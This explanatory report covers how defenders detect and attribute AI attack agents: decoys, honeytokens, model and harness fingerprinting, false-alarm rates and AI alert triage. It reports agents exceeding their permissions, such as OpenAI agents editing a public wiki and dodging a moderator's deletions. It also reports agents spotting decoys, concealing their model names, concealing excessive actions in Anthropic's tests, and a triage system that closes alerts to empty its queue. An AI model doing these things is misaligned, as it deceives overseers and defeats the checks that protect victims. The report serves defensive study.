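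Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest using decoys to monitor a company's own AI agents too. An agent that reviews code has no reason to open a fake payroll database, so opening one means it has gone beyond its assigned work. An outsider may have hijacked the agent, an employee may have changed its instructions, or it may have acted on its own. An AI developer could also plant files that look like model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and set an alarm for any attempt to copy them.

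A similar method might catch an agent that has escaped human control. To keep running, it would need computing power, access to cloud accounts or money. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose placing decoys near clusters of AI chips, stores of cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, or setting up fake financial services where an agent might try to open an account. They think such decoys could be one of the few early warning systems for escaped agents. Their proposal resembles the honeypot network Ozyrus suggested on LessWrong, but it puts decoys beside real resources as well as on the open internet.

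Criminals want the same things as rogue AI agents. The "Skynet" tool searched for free computing power and leaked keys, and Symantec wrote that these features "point to a design meant to sustain itself", with each break-in able to provide resources for the next. But human operators had written its instructions. A decoy wallet or cloud account would have recorded much the same theft whether or not anyone was in charge. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that telling these cases apart is an unsolved problem.

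A decoy that poses as a model has a better chance than other decoys of identifying a rogue agent, because it receives the agent's instructions and perhaps a record of its earlier steps. Finding no human order there would still be weak evidence that the agent is rogue, since an operator might have given the order elsewhere. An agent that brought its own model would never contact the decoy for help with reasoning.

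### Agents that recognise decoys

Deception fails if the agent recognises it. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) tested how well an AI attack agent could recognise open-source honeypots, including Cowrie, the program on which Palisade built its own. The agent identified 19% of them without special guidance and 97% when its prompt explained the signs of a decoy. It had almost the same evidence in both cases, but without the explanation it usually didn't interpret that evidence as a sign of deception.

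In this experiment, the suspicious agent mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time, so its suspicion rarely protected the real service. Knowledge of decoys can also spread quickly among agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that a human hacker has to learn the signs of a decoy, whereas every user of a popular harness benefits as soon as its makers add a check for them.

The 97% figure applies to widely available honeypots with known signs, and less familiar decoys may do better. Honeypot designers have long had to choose between simple imitations, which are safe but easy to recognise, and real systems, which are convincing but give an intruder more to exploit. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to avoid this trade-off by having a language model generate the decoy's responses. It concludes that such decoys are best suited to catching AI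 agents, because scripts don't need that much realism and skilled people are likely to see through the decoys.

Vero and colleagues' experiments support this. Their agents had the option to report that a target was a honeypot. They identified simple rule-based decoys most of the time, but in most of the combinations tested they identified well under 40% of decoys that used a language model. The main exception was Google's Gemini CLI, which also mistook many real applications for decoys. The language-model decoys also kept attackers busy for longer, drawing an average of 78.5 requests compared with 30.7 for the rule-based ones, and usually cost less to run than the agents attacking them.

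Their main weakness was slowness. The models typically took 3 to 14 seconds to answer, and the agents repeatedly cited slow responses as a reason for suspicion. In a further test against Gemini CLI, a faster model cut the delay to 0.6 seconds, and reusing stored answers cut it to 0.2. However, the stored answers raised the share of decoys that the agent recognised from 50% to 79%. A decoy has to be quick and consistent, and these experiments did not produce one that was both.

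Honeytokens avoid much of this problem. An agent can examine a suspicious server before attacking it, but it can't tell whether a password works without trying it, and trying a fake one sets off the alarm. The agent can still avoid the alarm by refusing to use any password that looks too easy to find. That would protect real passwords stored in similar places, but the administrator wouldn't learn that the agent had been there.

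Experience with human attackers also suggests that knowing about decoys isn't enough to avoid them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues in which all 120 professional security testers interacted extensively with a network's decoys, even when they knew decoys were present. Cordeiro and colleagues, who seem to describe the same experiment but count 130 testers, add that a warning about deception slowed the testers and made them work harder.

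The mere possibility of a decoy may slow AI agents less than it slows people. When Vero and colleagues told their agents that a target might be a honeypot, the agents' success against real, vulnerable applications did not consistently fall. Claude Code, for example, broke into 92.5% of them without the warning and 98.8% with it. Defenders may therefore have to rely on agents touching the decoys.

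An agent that recognises a decoy may also use it instead of leaving. Cordeiro and colleagues showed that an attacker could disable one open-source honeypot and make another give out false information, and they reported the flaws to the programs' maintainers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention a case in which attackers fed the domain names of legitimate security companies to research honeypots, and other security operators then blocked those domains. A counter-agent that sent warnings automatically could make the same mistake and report an innocent company to thousands of administrators. It should look for independent evidence before naming anyone in a warning based on a honeypot.

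## Working out which model is behind an attack

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know whose agent it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July 2026, attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system. The company believed the harness was one for security research but had not identified the model, according to a passage that the blogger Willison quotes. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. Hugging Face had already contained the attack, but if it had still been going on, the company would not have known to call OpenAI, which could switch the agents off.

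If a warning names the model, the administrator knows which developer to contact, and the developer has a reason to search its records. If anyone can download the model, its developer can't stop the attack, but a company that hosts the model for the attacker might be able to. If the warning also names the harness, administrators can test their defences against the same software. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) argues that identifying the model behind a scam chatbot would let fraud investigators trace the scam to the company providing the model.

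### What the defender has to work with

The easiest way to identify a model is to question it. LLMmap, an earlier tool, sends an application eight chosen questions and identifies its model from the answers. The victim of an attack can't question the model, and sees only the requests that reach its servers and any commands the agent runs there, not the model's messages or reasoning. Pasquini and colleagues call this setting "blind and passive".

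Attackers occasionally reveal which model they are using by mistake, but most victims can't count on this. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified the model DeepSeek and the harness Hermes Agent in one campaign because the attacker had exposed session logs and configuration files.

However, defenders control the systems that the agent is trying to enter. A decoy can require a visitor to supply something before going further, and some requirements reveal more than others about which model is behind the attack. Pasquini and colleagues call the measure of this difference discriminative power.

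The discriminative power of one step of a decoy is the average total variation distance between the answers of two different agents, taken over all pairs. To calculate the distance for a pair, the absolute differences between the two agents' probabilities of giving each possible answer are added up and halved. The distance is 0 if the two agents have the same probability of giving each answer, and 1 if they have no possible answers in common.

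Suppose a decoy asks why the visitor needs a password, and two models choose between three answers:

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled maintenance | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Security check | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Emergency repair | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The differences add up to 1, so the distance is 0.5. Because there is only one pair of models, the discriminative power is also 0.5. If both models are equally likely to visit, a defender who guesses A after "scheduled maintenance", B after "emergency repair" and tosses a coin after "security check" will be right 75% of the time. A second, independent answer with the same probabilities raises this to 82.5%. A written paragraph contains many small choices of this kind, so it can provide much more evidence of which model wrote it than a single answer can.

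Because discriminative power is an average, a high score can hide a serious weakness. With fifteen models, a step that perfectly separated 104 of the 105 pairs and failed completely on the last would score 0.99, yet the defender could never tell the two models in that last pair apart. A warning would still reach the right company if both models came from the same developer, but if they came from competitors, half the warnings about them might go to the wrong one.

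### Decoys that require a name and a text

Pasquini and colleagues built their system, Shibboleth, around decoys with high discriminative power. The name comes from a biblical story in which people revealed their origin by how they pronounced the word "shibboleth". One decoy imitates a server that gives AI agents access to tools, and appears to hold passwords and keys for a network of electrical substations. A visiting agent goes through three steps:

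1. To open a session, the agent has to state which model it runs on. The decoy rejects malformed names, obvious placeholders and models that are no longer available.
2. The agent asks for a site's keys, and the server requests short texts in return, such as a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change.
3. Once the server has accepted the last text, it releases the fake credentials.

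Agents often name their model correctly, but they also give many false names. Across three decoys that requested the model's name, agents gave the true one at some point in 89% of attacks and at least one false name in 32%. Most false names were placeholders, company names alone or the names of retired models. Thirteen of the 15 models tested gave the name of the same retired version of Claude. In one attack, Grok-4.6 opened or tried to open 123 sessions under 69 different spellings of various names.

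The system resolves most of this confusion by ignoring names on a list of common false ones and taking the first valid name that remains. This rule identified the right model in 89% of attacks, compared with 76% for taking the first name given.

The researchers also tried to get the name more directly by adapting a published prompt injection to ask the agent for its model and harness. The injection never obtained a true name in 30 attacks, while the decoy with a required name field obtained one in 14 of 15. Every agent that encountered the injection recognised it, and many then told their operator that the server was a trap. The team tried only one injection, and a better one might have more success, but the required field has the advantage of looking like part of the service.

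The texts from an attack can help identify the model behind it, even if the model gives a false name. The system breaks each text into sequences of two to five characters and gives more weight to sequences that are rare in other texts. It then averages the results for the attack and guesses the known model whose stored average is closest. The defender can add a new model by recording a few simulated attacks with it, without retraining the whole system.

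The team also used AI agents to design the decoys. One agent built a decoy, others attacked it, and another tried to sort the recorded attacks by model without knowing which model had carried out each one. The designers also interviewed the attacking agents afterwards about whether they had suspected a trap. Automating the design matters because a decoy becomes less useful once attackers know about it.

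### Tests for the harness

The harness has less influence on what the agent writes, so Pasquini and colleagues built a separate decoy to identify it. The decoy imitates a system for updating a fleet of machines and tests how the harness carries out ordinary work:

- **Secrets.** A log contains three fake credentials in different formats. Some harnesses hide part of anything that looks like a secret before the model reads it. OpenClaw hides a password inside a web address, for example, while Hermes Agent leaves it visible. If the agent logs in with that full password, the harness is probably not OpenClaw.
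- **Time limits.** The decoy leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds. Some harnesses end the command after a fixed time, while others let it continue and allow the model to do something else. The decoy records when the connection closes and what arrives in the meantime.
- **Parallel calls.** The agent has to check several machines, and the decoy takes a second or two to answer each check. If the checks overlap, the harness probably runs several tool calls at once.

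These tests identified the right harness, out of four, in 92% of attacks. The system relied on firm evidence in only 44% of attacks. In another 47%, it relied on weaker signs that the model could also have produced, for instance by setting its own time limit. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the experiment can't fully separate that harness's effect from the model's.

The researchers wrote the rules before the attacks, after reading the default settings of about twenty harnesses, so the rules can point to a harness the first time it visits the decoy. They are less useful against operators who change the defaults.

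### How much depends on the agent's honesty

The table shows how often each decoy identified the correct model out of 15. The ranges include tests with a harness or type of task that was missing from the training data.

| Decoy | Name given by the agent | Writing style | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server | 88% | 36–45% | 90–91% |
| Office for approving system changes | 90% | 51–54% | 92% |
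| Remote login server | 84% | – | – |

Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so style is evidence of which model is behind an agent. But the combined accuracy of 90–92% comes mostly from agents giving their own names. The figures are also limited because the tests included few leading commercial models. Their safeguards made them unsuitable for the attack tasks, but criminals who get around those safeguards may use these models.

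In a further test, Pasquini and colleagues told six models to conceal their identity and give a particular false name. The models gave that name in 92% of attacks, and the combined method's accuracy fell from 100% to 8% because it accepts any valid name. Analysing style alone still identified the right model in 77% of attacks, compared with 81% without the instruction.

The researchers corrected this by having the system accept a name only if it has stored writing samples for that model, and otherwise rely on style. This raised accuracy against the concealed models to 79%. However, the correction worked because all three false names belonged to models without stored samples. If an agent falsely named a model for which the system has samples, the system would still accept the name. A counter-agent should compare the name with the style every time and report any conflict.

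The test also gives an optimistic picture of how well style identifies a model. The stored samples covered the same models, harnesses and type of task, and the models were told to hide their names without changing how they wrote. An attacker who also disguised the writing would probably be harder to identify.

### Identification from commands and clicks

Asking for names and texts requires a decoy that the agent will engage with. Other researchers have tried to identify models from what they would do anyway. *Trace* (Ediga and Chattopadhyay, 2026) used the commands that hacking agents typed on a honeypot. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it identified the right model family in 98% of sessions.

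That is higher than Shibboleth's result, but the test was much easier. It included seven models, one from each family, and all of them attacked the same practice scenario. The training and test sessions came from the same conditions, so a classifier could have learned how each model handles that scenario, which might help little on another server. With one model per family, the result also doesn't show that models from the same family behave alike.

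In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary browsing. They had 14 models look up information on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a script recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and the time between them. The best F1 score for identifying a single model was 96%, and the average across all the models and the four sets of tasks was about 75%.

Timing was the most useful evidence. Models differed in how long they waited before acting and in how much those pauses varied. Random delays confused the classifier, but its accuracy largely recovered after the researchers retrained it on delayed visits. It then relied more on actions, such as where the agent clicked. Timing may also reflect the computers running the model. The researchers found that changing the serving software for three of the models had little effect, but they did not vary the hardware or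 its location.

The method needs a fairly long visit, as the average score was only 0.27 after 10 recorded events and reached 0.72 after 100. A classifier trained on one harness performed little better than chance on another, but training on both brought the score back to 0.74–0.81. A site would therefore need examples of each model in each harness expected to visit it.

The method would suit a counter-agent mainly because it works on a normal website and needs no decoy. Its creators see it mainly as a danger, because a malicious website could identify a visiting agent's model and then choose a prompt injection known to work against it.

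### Models missing from the reference set

All these accuracy figures come from choosing among known models. The agent in a real attack may run on a model that nobody outside its developer has seen. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. No outside defender could have had samples of its behaviour. Shibboleth's style classifier always picks the closest known model, so it would have named the wrong one.

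The wrong name might still have led to the right company if the research model behaved like other OpenAI models. There is some support for this, since Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their classifier could identify model families as well as individual versions. In a warning, getting the developer right matters more than getting the version right.

A safer system would detect when no known model fits. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving one model out of the training data and checking whether the classifier could recognise it as unfamiliar. Most results were only somewhat better than chance. For the model that was easiest to identify when included in training, the classifier did worse than chance in three of the four sets of tasks.

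In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) got better results with a method called LIDAR, partly because they could give the agent its instructions. They gave it small programming tasks and recorded whether it tested its changes, how it recovered from an error, and what it did when a test contradicted the instructions. LIDAR identified 24 known models with 91–99% accuracy, depending on the harness. When the researchers added unfamiliar models and allowed the answer "unknown", LIDAR correctly named 71–76% of samples from known models and wrongly attributed 12–15% of samples from unfamiliar models to known ones.

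Those errors become serious if most attackers use unfamiliar models. Suppose only 10 of 100 attacks come from known models, and the system names 73% of these correctly but also attributes 12% of the other 90 to known models. It would produce about 7 correct names and 11 wrong ones. A victim would probably do worse, because Wang, Xie and colleagues chose the agent's tasks, which a victim can't do.

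Altered models are even harder to identify. Anyone can train a downloadable model further, which may change its behaviour, and a model trained on another's output may pick up some of its habits. Pasquini and colleagues suggest this may be one reason so many models gave the names of old Claude and GPT versions. Wang, Xie and colleagues cite an experiment, GhostPrint, in which a weaker model learned to copy another model's fingerprint. They have not tested LIDAR against such deliberate imitation, or against agents that switch between models. Without further evidence, a warning should therefore describe an agent as resembling a particular model, without accusing that model's developer.

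### From the model to the person responsible

Correctly naming the model doesn't identify the attacker, because a popular model has many users. An attacker can also change models. Unit 42 found that the operator who attacked through DeepSeek had configured several other models, including Qwen. A counter-agent that treated each model as a different attacker would have counted one person's campaign as several.

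The evidence needed to find the person behind an agent is usually split between the victim and the company that runs the model. The victim sees the agent's actions but not the account behind it. The company sees the account and the text sent to the model, but not what the harness does with the replies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking the two sets of evidence with a canary, a distinctive piece of content that the agent will read and pass to its model.

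For example, investigators could put an invented reference number in a message to a scam agent and note when the agent read it. They would then ask AI companies to search their logs from around that time for the number. A match would lead to an account, which the company could warn, restrict or suspend. If investigators had already identified the model, they would know which company to ask first.

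Chocron and colleagues found that such codes worked almost perfectly when the agent's operator wasn't trying to avoid them. A hostile operator could destroy the code by rewriting incoming text. For these cases, the researchers use a secret combination of broader features, such as the topic and tone of a conversation. The agent needs these features to do its job, so removing them should make it less effective.

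The method works only if an AI company keeps logs and agrees to search them. Chocron and colleagues want only authorised bodies to be able to request a search. The method doesn't work for agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. Attackers also steal access to AI services, so the account a search turns up may belong to another victim, and investigators would still have to find out who was using it.

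## False alarms and missed agents

When rogue bots are rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false even if it classifies almost every visitor correctly.

### How rarity defeats an accurate detector

Reworr and Volkov counted 8 potential AI agents among 8,130,731 attempts on Palisade's honeypot. If all eight were real, a detector that caught them all and wrongly flagged 0.01% of the other attempts would raise about 813 false alarms, and only about 1% of its alerts would be right. For half of its alerts to be right, it could raise only eight false alarms, or about one per million attempts.

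Axelsson (1999) made this argument about ordinary intruders in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base rate is how common something is, and the fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone. Axelsson imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector catches 70% of those 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about 58% of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 2% are real, even if it catches all 20.

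Axelsson expected users of a detector that often raised false alarms to start ignoring all its alarms, including the real ones. For the same reason, burglars preferred to defeat electronic alarms in the daytime, when guards were used to false ones. System administrators would start ignoring a counter-agent's warnings even sooner if they had never asked for them.

A larger share of alerts are correct when rogue agents are more common. The table shows this for a million visits with the same detector, which catches every rogue agent and wrongly flags 0.01% of other visits.

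| Rogue agents' share of visits | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |

Axelsson did not expect the false alarm problem to ease through attacks becoming a larger share of logged activity, because he thought faster computers would increase log volume more quickly than the number of intruders grew. Attack agents could prove him wrong, but at a site where one visit in 1,000 is an attack, the attacks themselves are a more serious problem than false alarms.

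Growth in harmless agents increases false alarms, because these agents resemble rogue ones more than people do. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless agents and 0.01% of people. If harmless agents make up 1% of a million visits, the detector raises about 200 false alarms. If their share grows to 10%, it raises about 1,090, even if the number of rogue agents stays the same.

### Combining signals

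Most single tests can't achieve a false positive rate of one in a million, but two weaker tests may reach it together. Suppose each test flags 90% of agents and 0.1% of other visits. At Palisade's honeypot, either test alone would raise about 8,100 false alarms. If the system raises an alert only when both tests flag a visitor, false alarms fall to about 8, and the system still catches six or seven of the eight agents. The share of alerts that are correct rises from about 0.1% to about 44%.

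Combining tests works only if their errors are independent. A customer who uses privacy software on a company network may have both an unusual browser and a data-centre address, so tests for those two signs would often be wrong about the same person. It helps to choose tests that fail for different reasons, as Palisade's hidden text and timing test do.

Roelofs et al. (2024) combined weak signals from the alerts of a company with more than 50,000 employees. Their model found all 592 known attacks with only two false positives, but a test like this can't count attacks that nobody had identified. It also covers ordinary attacks on one company, for which there were hundreds of examples to learn from, and nobody has a comparable collection of rogue agents.

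### Alerts that are correct but unimportant

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) studied the network alerts of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, where a team of nine handled security. Between 2018 and 2022, the team's monitoring tool produced more than 115 million alerts, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day. Only 0.01% were related to a successful attack.

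Most of the rest were not mistakes in the usual sense. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detected an event that had a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated program that the organisation had chosen to keep. In *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, analysts (the staff who review alerts) said much the same about their own tools.

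Harmless AI agents will trigger many alerts, as the shopping agents at the telecom carrier did. Better fingerprinting can't prevent these alerts, so the administrator has to tell the system which agents are welcome and what they may do.

The 0.01% figure also makes the team's position look worse than it was, because one attack can set off many alerts. In November 2021 an intruder got into a database server at the centre and used it to attack other machines, which set off about 1,100 alerts. The team blocked the server the same day. Over two decades the team detected about two thirds of successful attacks on the day they happened, though investigating them took 53 days on average.

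The missed attacks are more worrying than the false alarms. Network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks during the alert study, so a team relying on those alerts alone would have missed all four even if it had eliminated every false alarm. The centre also had other sources of evidence, and its research network is unusually open, which makes it a poor guide to a bank or an online shop.

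### When an attacker has to keep trying

A detector that misses most hostile actions can still be useful, because an intruder rarely succeeds at the first attempt. Suppose an agent has to get past a barrier, such as a login page. Each try succeeds with probability p, and the defender notices each failure with probability d and expels the agent. If the agent fails unnoticed, it simply tries again. The contest therefore ends only when the agent gets through or the defender notices a failure, and the agent's chance of getting through unseen is

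p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p = 0.1 and d = 0.01, the agent has about a 92% chance of passing a barrier before the defender notices it, and about a 65% chance of passing five such barriers in a row. If the defender notices one failure in ten instead of one in a hundred, these chances fall to about 53% and 4%. The defender still misses 90% of the failures, but an agent would fail about 45 times on average before passing all five barriers, and any one of those failures can give it away.

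*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) presents a similar model, in which a barrier also stays broken once an attacker gets past it. Lohn calculates the chance of staying unseen by raising the chance of missing one failure, 1 − d, to the power of the average number of failures. For the five barriers above, this gives 0.99^45, or about 64%, when d is 1%, and 0.9^45, or about 0.9%, when d is 10%.

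The second result is much lower than 4% because Lohn's formula assumes that every attacker has average luck. But some attackers need far fewer tries, and they are the most likely to escape notice. When d = 0.1, attackers who pass all five barriers have failed only about 21 times on average.

The difference grows when there are many attackers. In Lohn's main example, 100,000 attackers face 15 barriers, with p and d both 5%, and Lohn puts the chance of at least one breach below 5%. Allowing for luck raises it to about 99%. Small improvements can still offset a huge number of attackers, as Lohn concludes. Adding seven barriers would bring the chance of a breach back below 5%, and doubling d to 10% instead would reduce it to about 1%.

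Both calculations assume that p stays the same after every failure, which is wrong if agents learn from their mistakes. Suppose each barrier has ten possible weak points, only one of which works, and the agent never tries the same one twice. Its first try still has a 10% chance of working, but it needs at most ten tries. With d = 0.1, its chance of passing five barriers unseen rises from 4% to about 12%.

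Agents could do more damage if they share their discoveries, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Lohn assumes that attackers don't share, for fear that defenders will listen in, and that a defender who catches one attacker repairs every barrier it had broken. If agents share what they learn and the defender repairs only part of the damage, each expelled agent's replacement can continue from where that agent stopped. However, the model also leaves out an advantage for defenders, which is that changing a stolen password after catching one attacker locks out any others who had found it.

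### Three ways agents strain detection

Mittelsteadt and colleagues rely on Lohn's model when they argue that governments and companies should invest in detection. They also expect agents to make detection harder.

Detectors may miss agents whose behaviour varies. Many security tools look for known threats, such as a particular piece of malicious code. In 2025 Google described a malicious program, PROMPTFLUX, that prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite its entire code every hour, so a description of the old code quickly goes out of date. Other tools look for departures from normal activity, but an agent can keep its activity below the level that triggers an alert, or use the same tools as a company's own maintenance agents. This risk is largely a forecast, and the fingerprinting studies found that agents still share habits that come from their harness, even when their individual steps vary.

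Attackers can also split their activity across providers, as the hackers who attacked the Mexican government did. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which a combination of two models, Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus, produced malicious code in 43% of cases, compared with 3% for models working alone. Anthropic could follow the GTG-1002 campaign because the attackers ran it through Claude, which they may not do again. Splitting an attack lowers d for every observer, including a counter-agent, even if their combined evidence would be enough to expose it.

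The third reason is scale. Skilled attacks used to need scarce human experts, so a security team could investigate the few it faced carefully and handle the rest with routine procedures. If agents can carry out skilled attacks on thousands of organisations at once, far more alerts will need careful investigation. Each alert would be more likely to be real because attacks would be more common, but someone would still have to read it. Many of the organisations that share warnings cover only one industry or country, and could miss a campaign that spans several.

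### How many alerts people can read

Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a finding that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and leave 67% unreviewed. The numbers come from Vectra AI's *2023 State of Threat Detection* (2023), a survey of 2,000 analysts at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The analysts also said 83% of their alerts were false positives. All these figures are the analysts' own estimates, and Vectra AI, which commissioned the survey, sells threat detection.

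Alert numbers have since fallen, at least in the company's surveys. Vectra AI (2026) surveyed 1,450 security staff and managers, and Techzine reports that the daily average fell from 3,832 alerts in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025, when 63% went unaddressed. Individual teams can differ widely from these averages. The supercomputing centre's nine staff had at least eight times as many alerts from a single monitoring tool, though some were handled automatically.

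A modest detector is less useful when staff leave some of its flags unread. In the five-barrier example, a detector that flags one failure in ten cuts the agent's chance of success to 4% if someone acts on every flag. If staff read only a third of the flags, chosen at random, d falls to about 0.033 and the agent's chance rises to 27%.

AI could help staff read more alerts. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts who used an AI tool finished investigations 45% faster in one scenario and 61% faster in another. The study randomly assigned 148 people to work with or without the tool, which makes the gain in speed fairly convincing. They investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to stored files and the other about failed logins. Dropzone AI, which makes the tool, supported the project, although the alliance says the company had no influence on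 the content.

The evidence on accuracy is less clear. The Cloud Security Alliance announced that analysts with the tool were 22% and 29% more accurate in two scenarios. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports scores of 97% with the tool and 86% without it in one scenario, and 85% and 81% in the other, improvements of about 13% and 5%. The two accounts may use different measures.

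If the time saving applied to every alert, a team that now reads 33% of its alerts could read between 60% and 85%. This estimate is optimistic, because the study covered only alerts that already needed a person to confirm an attack. It didn't test whether AI can find those alerts among thousands of false ones.

In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) tested CyberAlly, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT models that sorts alerts. It helped defenders in exercises where a team of hackers attacked a simulated port. It could recommend actions and, with permission, disconnect machines or block addresses. Average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes, and the share of alerts that were false positives fell from 70% to 35%.

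These figures are weaker evidence than the alliance's because Mohsin and colleagues describe no comparison group, so practice or easier attacks could explain some of the improvement. The assistant had also learned from earlier exercises in the same series, an advantage it wouldn't have on an unfamiliar network. It sometimes blocked things by mistake, and analysts had to reverse the blocks. Mohsin and colleagues call its misclassifications rare but don't say how many real attacks it dismissed, the most important figure for a system meant to reduce alerts.

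### When the AI reading the alerts is wrong

An AI system that sorts alerts has to read text written by attackers. Visitors choose the software names and page addresses that appear in a server log, and intruders choose the names of the files they leave behind. An attacker could put instructions to the system in any of these (prompt injection), for example to make it treat an alert as harmless. No person would then see the warning, even if the original detector worked perfectly.

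Administrators can limit the damage by restricting what the system may do. It could raise an alert's priority on its own but need a person's approval to close certain kinds of alerts. Alerts from honeypots and honeytokens could bypass it, since they are few and nearly always deserve attention.

The system could also learn to suppress alerts without an attacker's help. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that it might pursue a measurable substitute for its real goal, such as reducing the number of alerts. In the honeypot example, 813 of the detector's 821 alerts were false, so a system that closed all of them would be right 99% of the time and empty the queue, but it would miss every agent.

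Such a failure could be hard to notice. Many commercial tools explain their decisions in ordinary language, but an AI writes those explanations too, and they may not reflect how it reached the decision. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also point to Anthropic's tests, in which early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took excessive measures to complete difficult tasks and occasionally concealed them. Those tests didn't involve sorting alerts, but they are a reason not to rely on a system's own account of its work.

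The analysts who worked with CyberAlly began by checking everything it did and gave it more freedom as its record improved. Administrators can't tell from a good record on ordinary alerts how a system will handle text written to deceive it, so they would also need to plant test attacks, some containing hostile instructions, and see whether the alerts reach a person. Rereading a sample of closed alerts is a weaker check. If the system had closed all 821 alerts and staff reread 100 at random, they would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the eight agents.

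## Searching the open web for traces of agents

Detection software protects only the sites that install it. Many small, old websites have none, and hardly anyone watches them. In the spring of 2026, a large group of AI agents used one of them as a meeting place. Outside researchers found the agents' messages by reading public pages, so their search is the closest thing yet to a counter-agent that roams the web.

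### Asking a model where agents would go

After the attack on Hugging Face, four members of the Nightingale Collective began looking for other AI agents at large on the internet. They described what they found in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026), published on 4 September.

Among other methods, the researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, which kinds of website software might let an agent with restricted access leave text, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). Its answers included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis (sites that visitors can edit). When they asked for the best-known examples, the second wiki program it listed was the one that DSEWiki appears to run on. DSEWiki is a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous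 decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. The researchers found thousands of posts by AI agents there.

One commenter on the LessWrong version of the report thought the agents had looked for suitable sites in much the same way, and that DSEWiki came early on their list too. Models trained on similar text may choose similar sites. If so, a counter-agent could use one model to predict where agents running on another will go. Willison suggests instead that OpenAI was still training the agents, and that rewards for success taught later ones to return to a wiki that had helped earlier ones. An outside model would then predict their choices less well, since it would not have had the same training. OpenAI has not explained how its agents chose the sites.

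Import AI (2026) reports that the researchers believe OpenAI had given the agents a web research task that let them read the internet but not write on it. Under those terms, the agents lacked OpenAI's permission to edit the wiki, which they mainly used to help each other with the task. The site's permission is less clear, because DSEWiki lets anyone edit. But once a moderator began deleting their pages, the agents had reason to know they were unwelcome.

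Published counts of the posts range from 15,000 to nearly 20,000. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that Von Arx and colleagues identified about 18,000 across all the sites they examined, about 17,000 of them on DSEWiki. The Reuters figure of "more than 15,000" edits is compatible with this. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) places all 18,000 on DSEWiki. A letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) mentions nearly 20,000, which may have been rounded up.

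### What a timely warning would have changed

The table shows the main events, most of them from Willison's summary of the report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test links on a practice page for the same wiki software |
| 24 May | Agents start posting lists of links on DSEWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the spam and cleans it up |
| 16 June | A week begins in which agents make about 13,000 edits |
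| 19 June | Agents notice the deletions and start making backup copies |
| 22 June | Activity drops to zero |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report |

Deleting pages by hand did not stop the agents. In the week from 16 June they averaged almost 1,900 edits a day. They also noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and gave their backup copies names beginning with "ZZZ".

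Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the wiki. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. The timing is consistent with this, but OpenAI hasn't said when it learned of the activity. The July edits suggest that the shutdown was incomplete or that other agents found the site later.

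Software could easily have detected the problem. On a wiki that gets about two edits a year, 20 in one day would equal a decade's activity. An alert on 24 May would have reached the administrator nine days before the moderator noticed anything. But old wikis also attract ordinary spam, so an alert that reported only a surge in edits would have led to the same slow cleanup.

A more useful warning would have said that the edits seemed to come from a large group of AI agents, that many of them used OpenAI's name, and that nearly all came from Microsoft's cloud. The administrator could then have suspended editing, blocked the addresses or written to OpenAI. About three quarters of the edits came in the week from 16 June, so two weeks after the moderator first noticed the spam, there was still time to prevent most of the damage.

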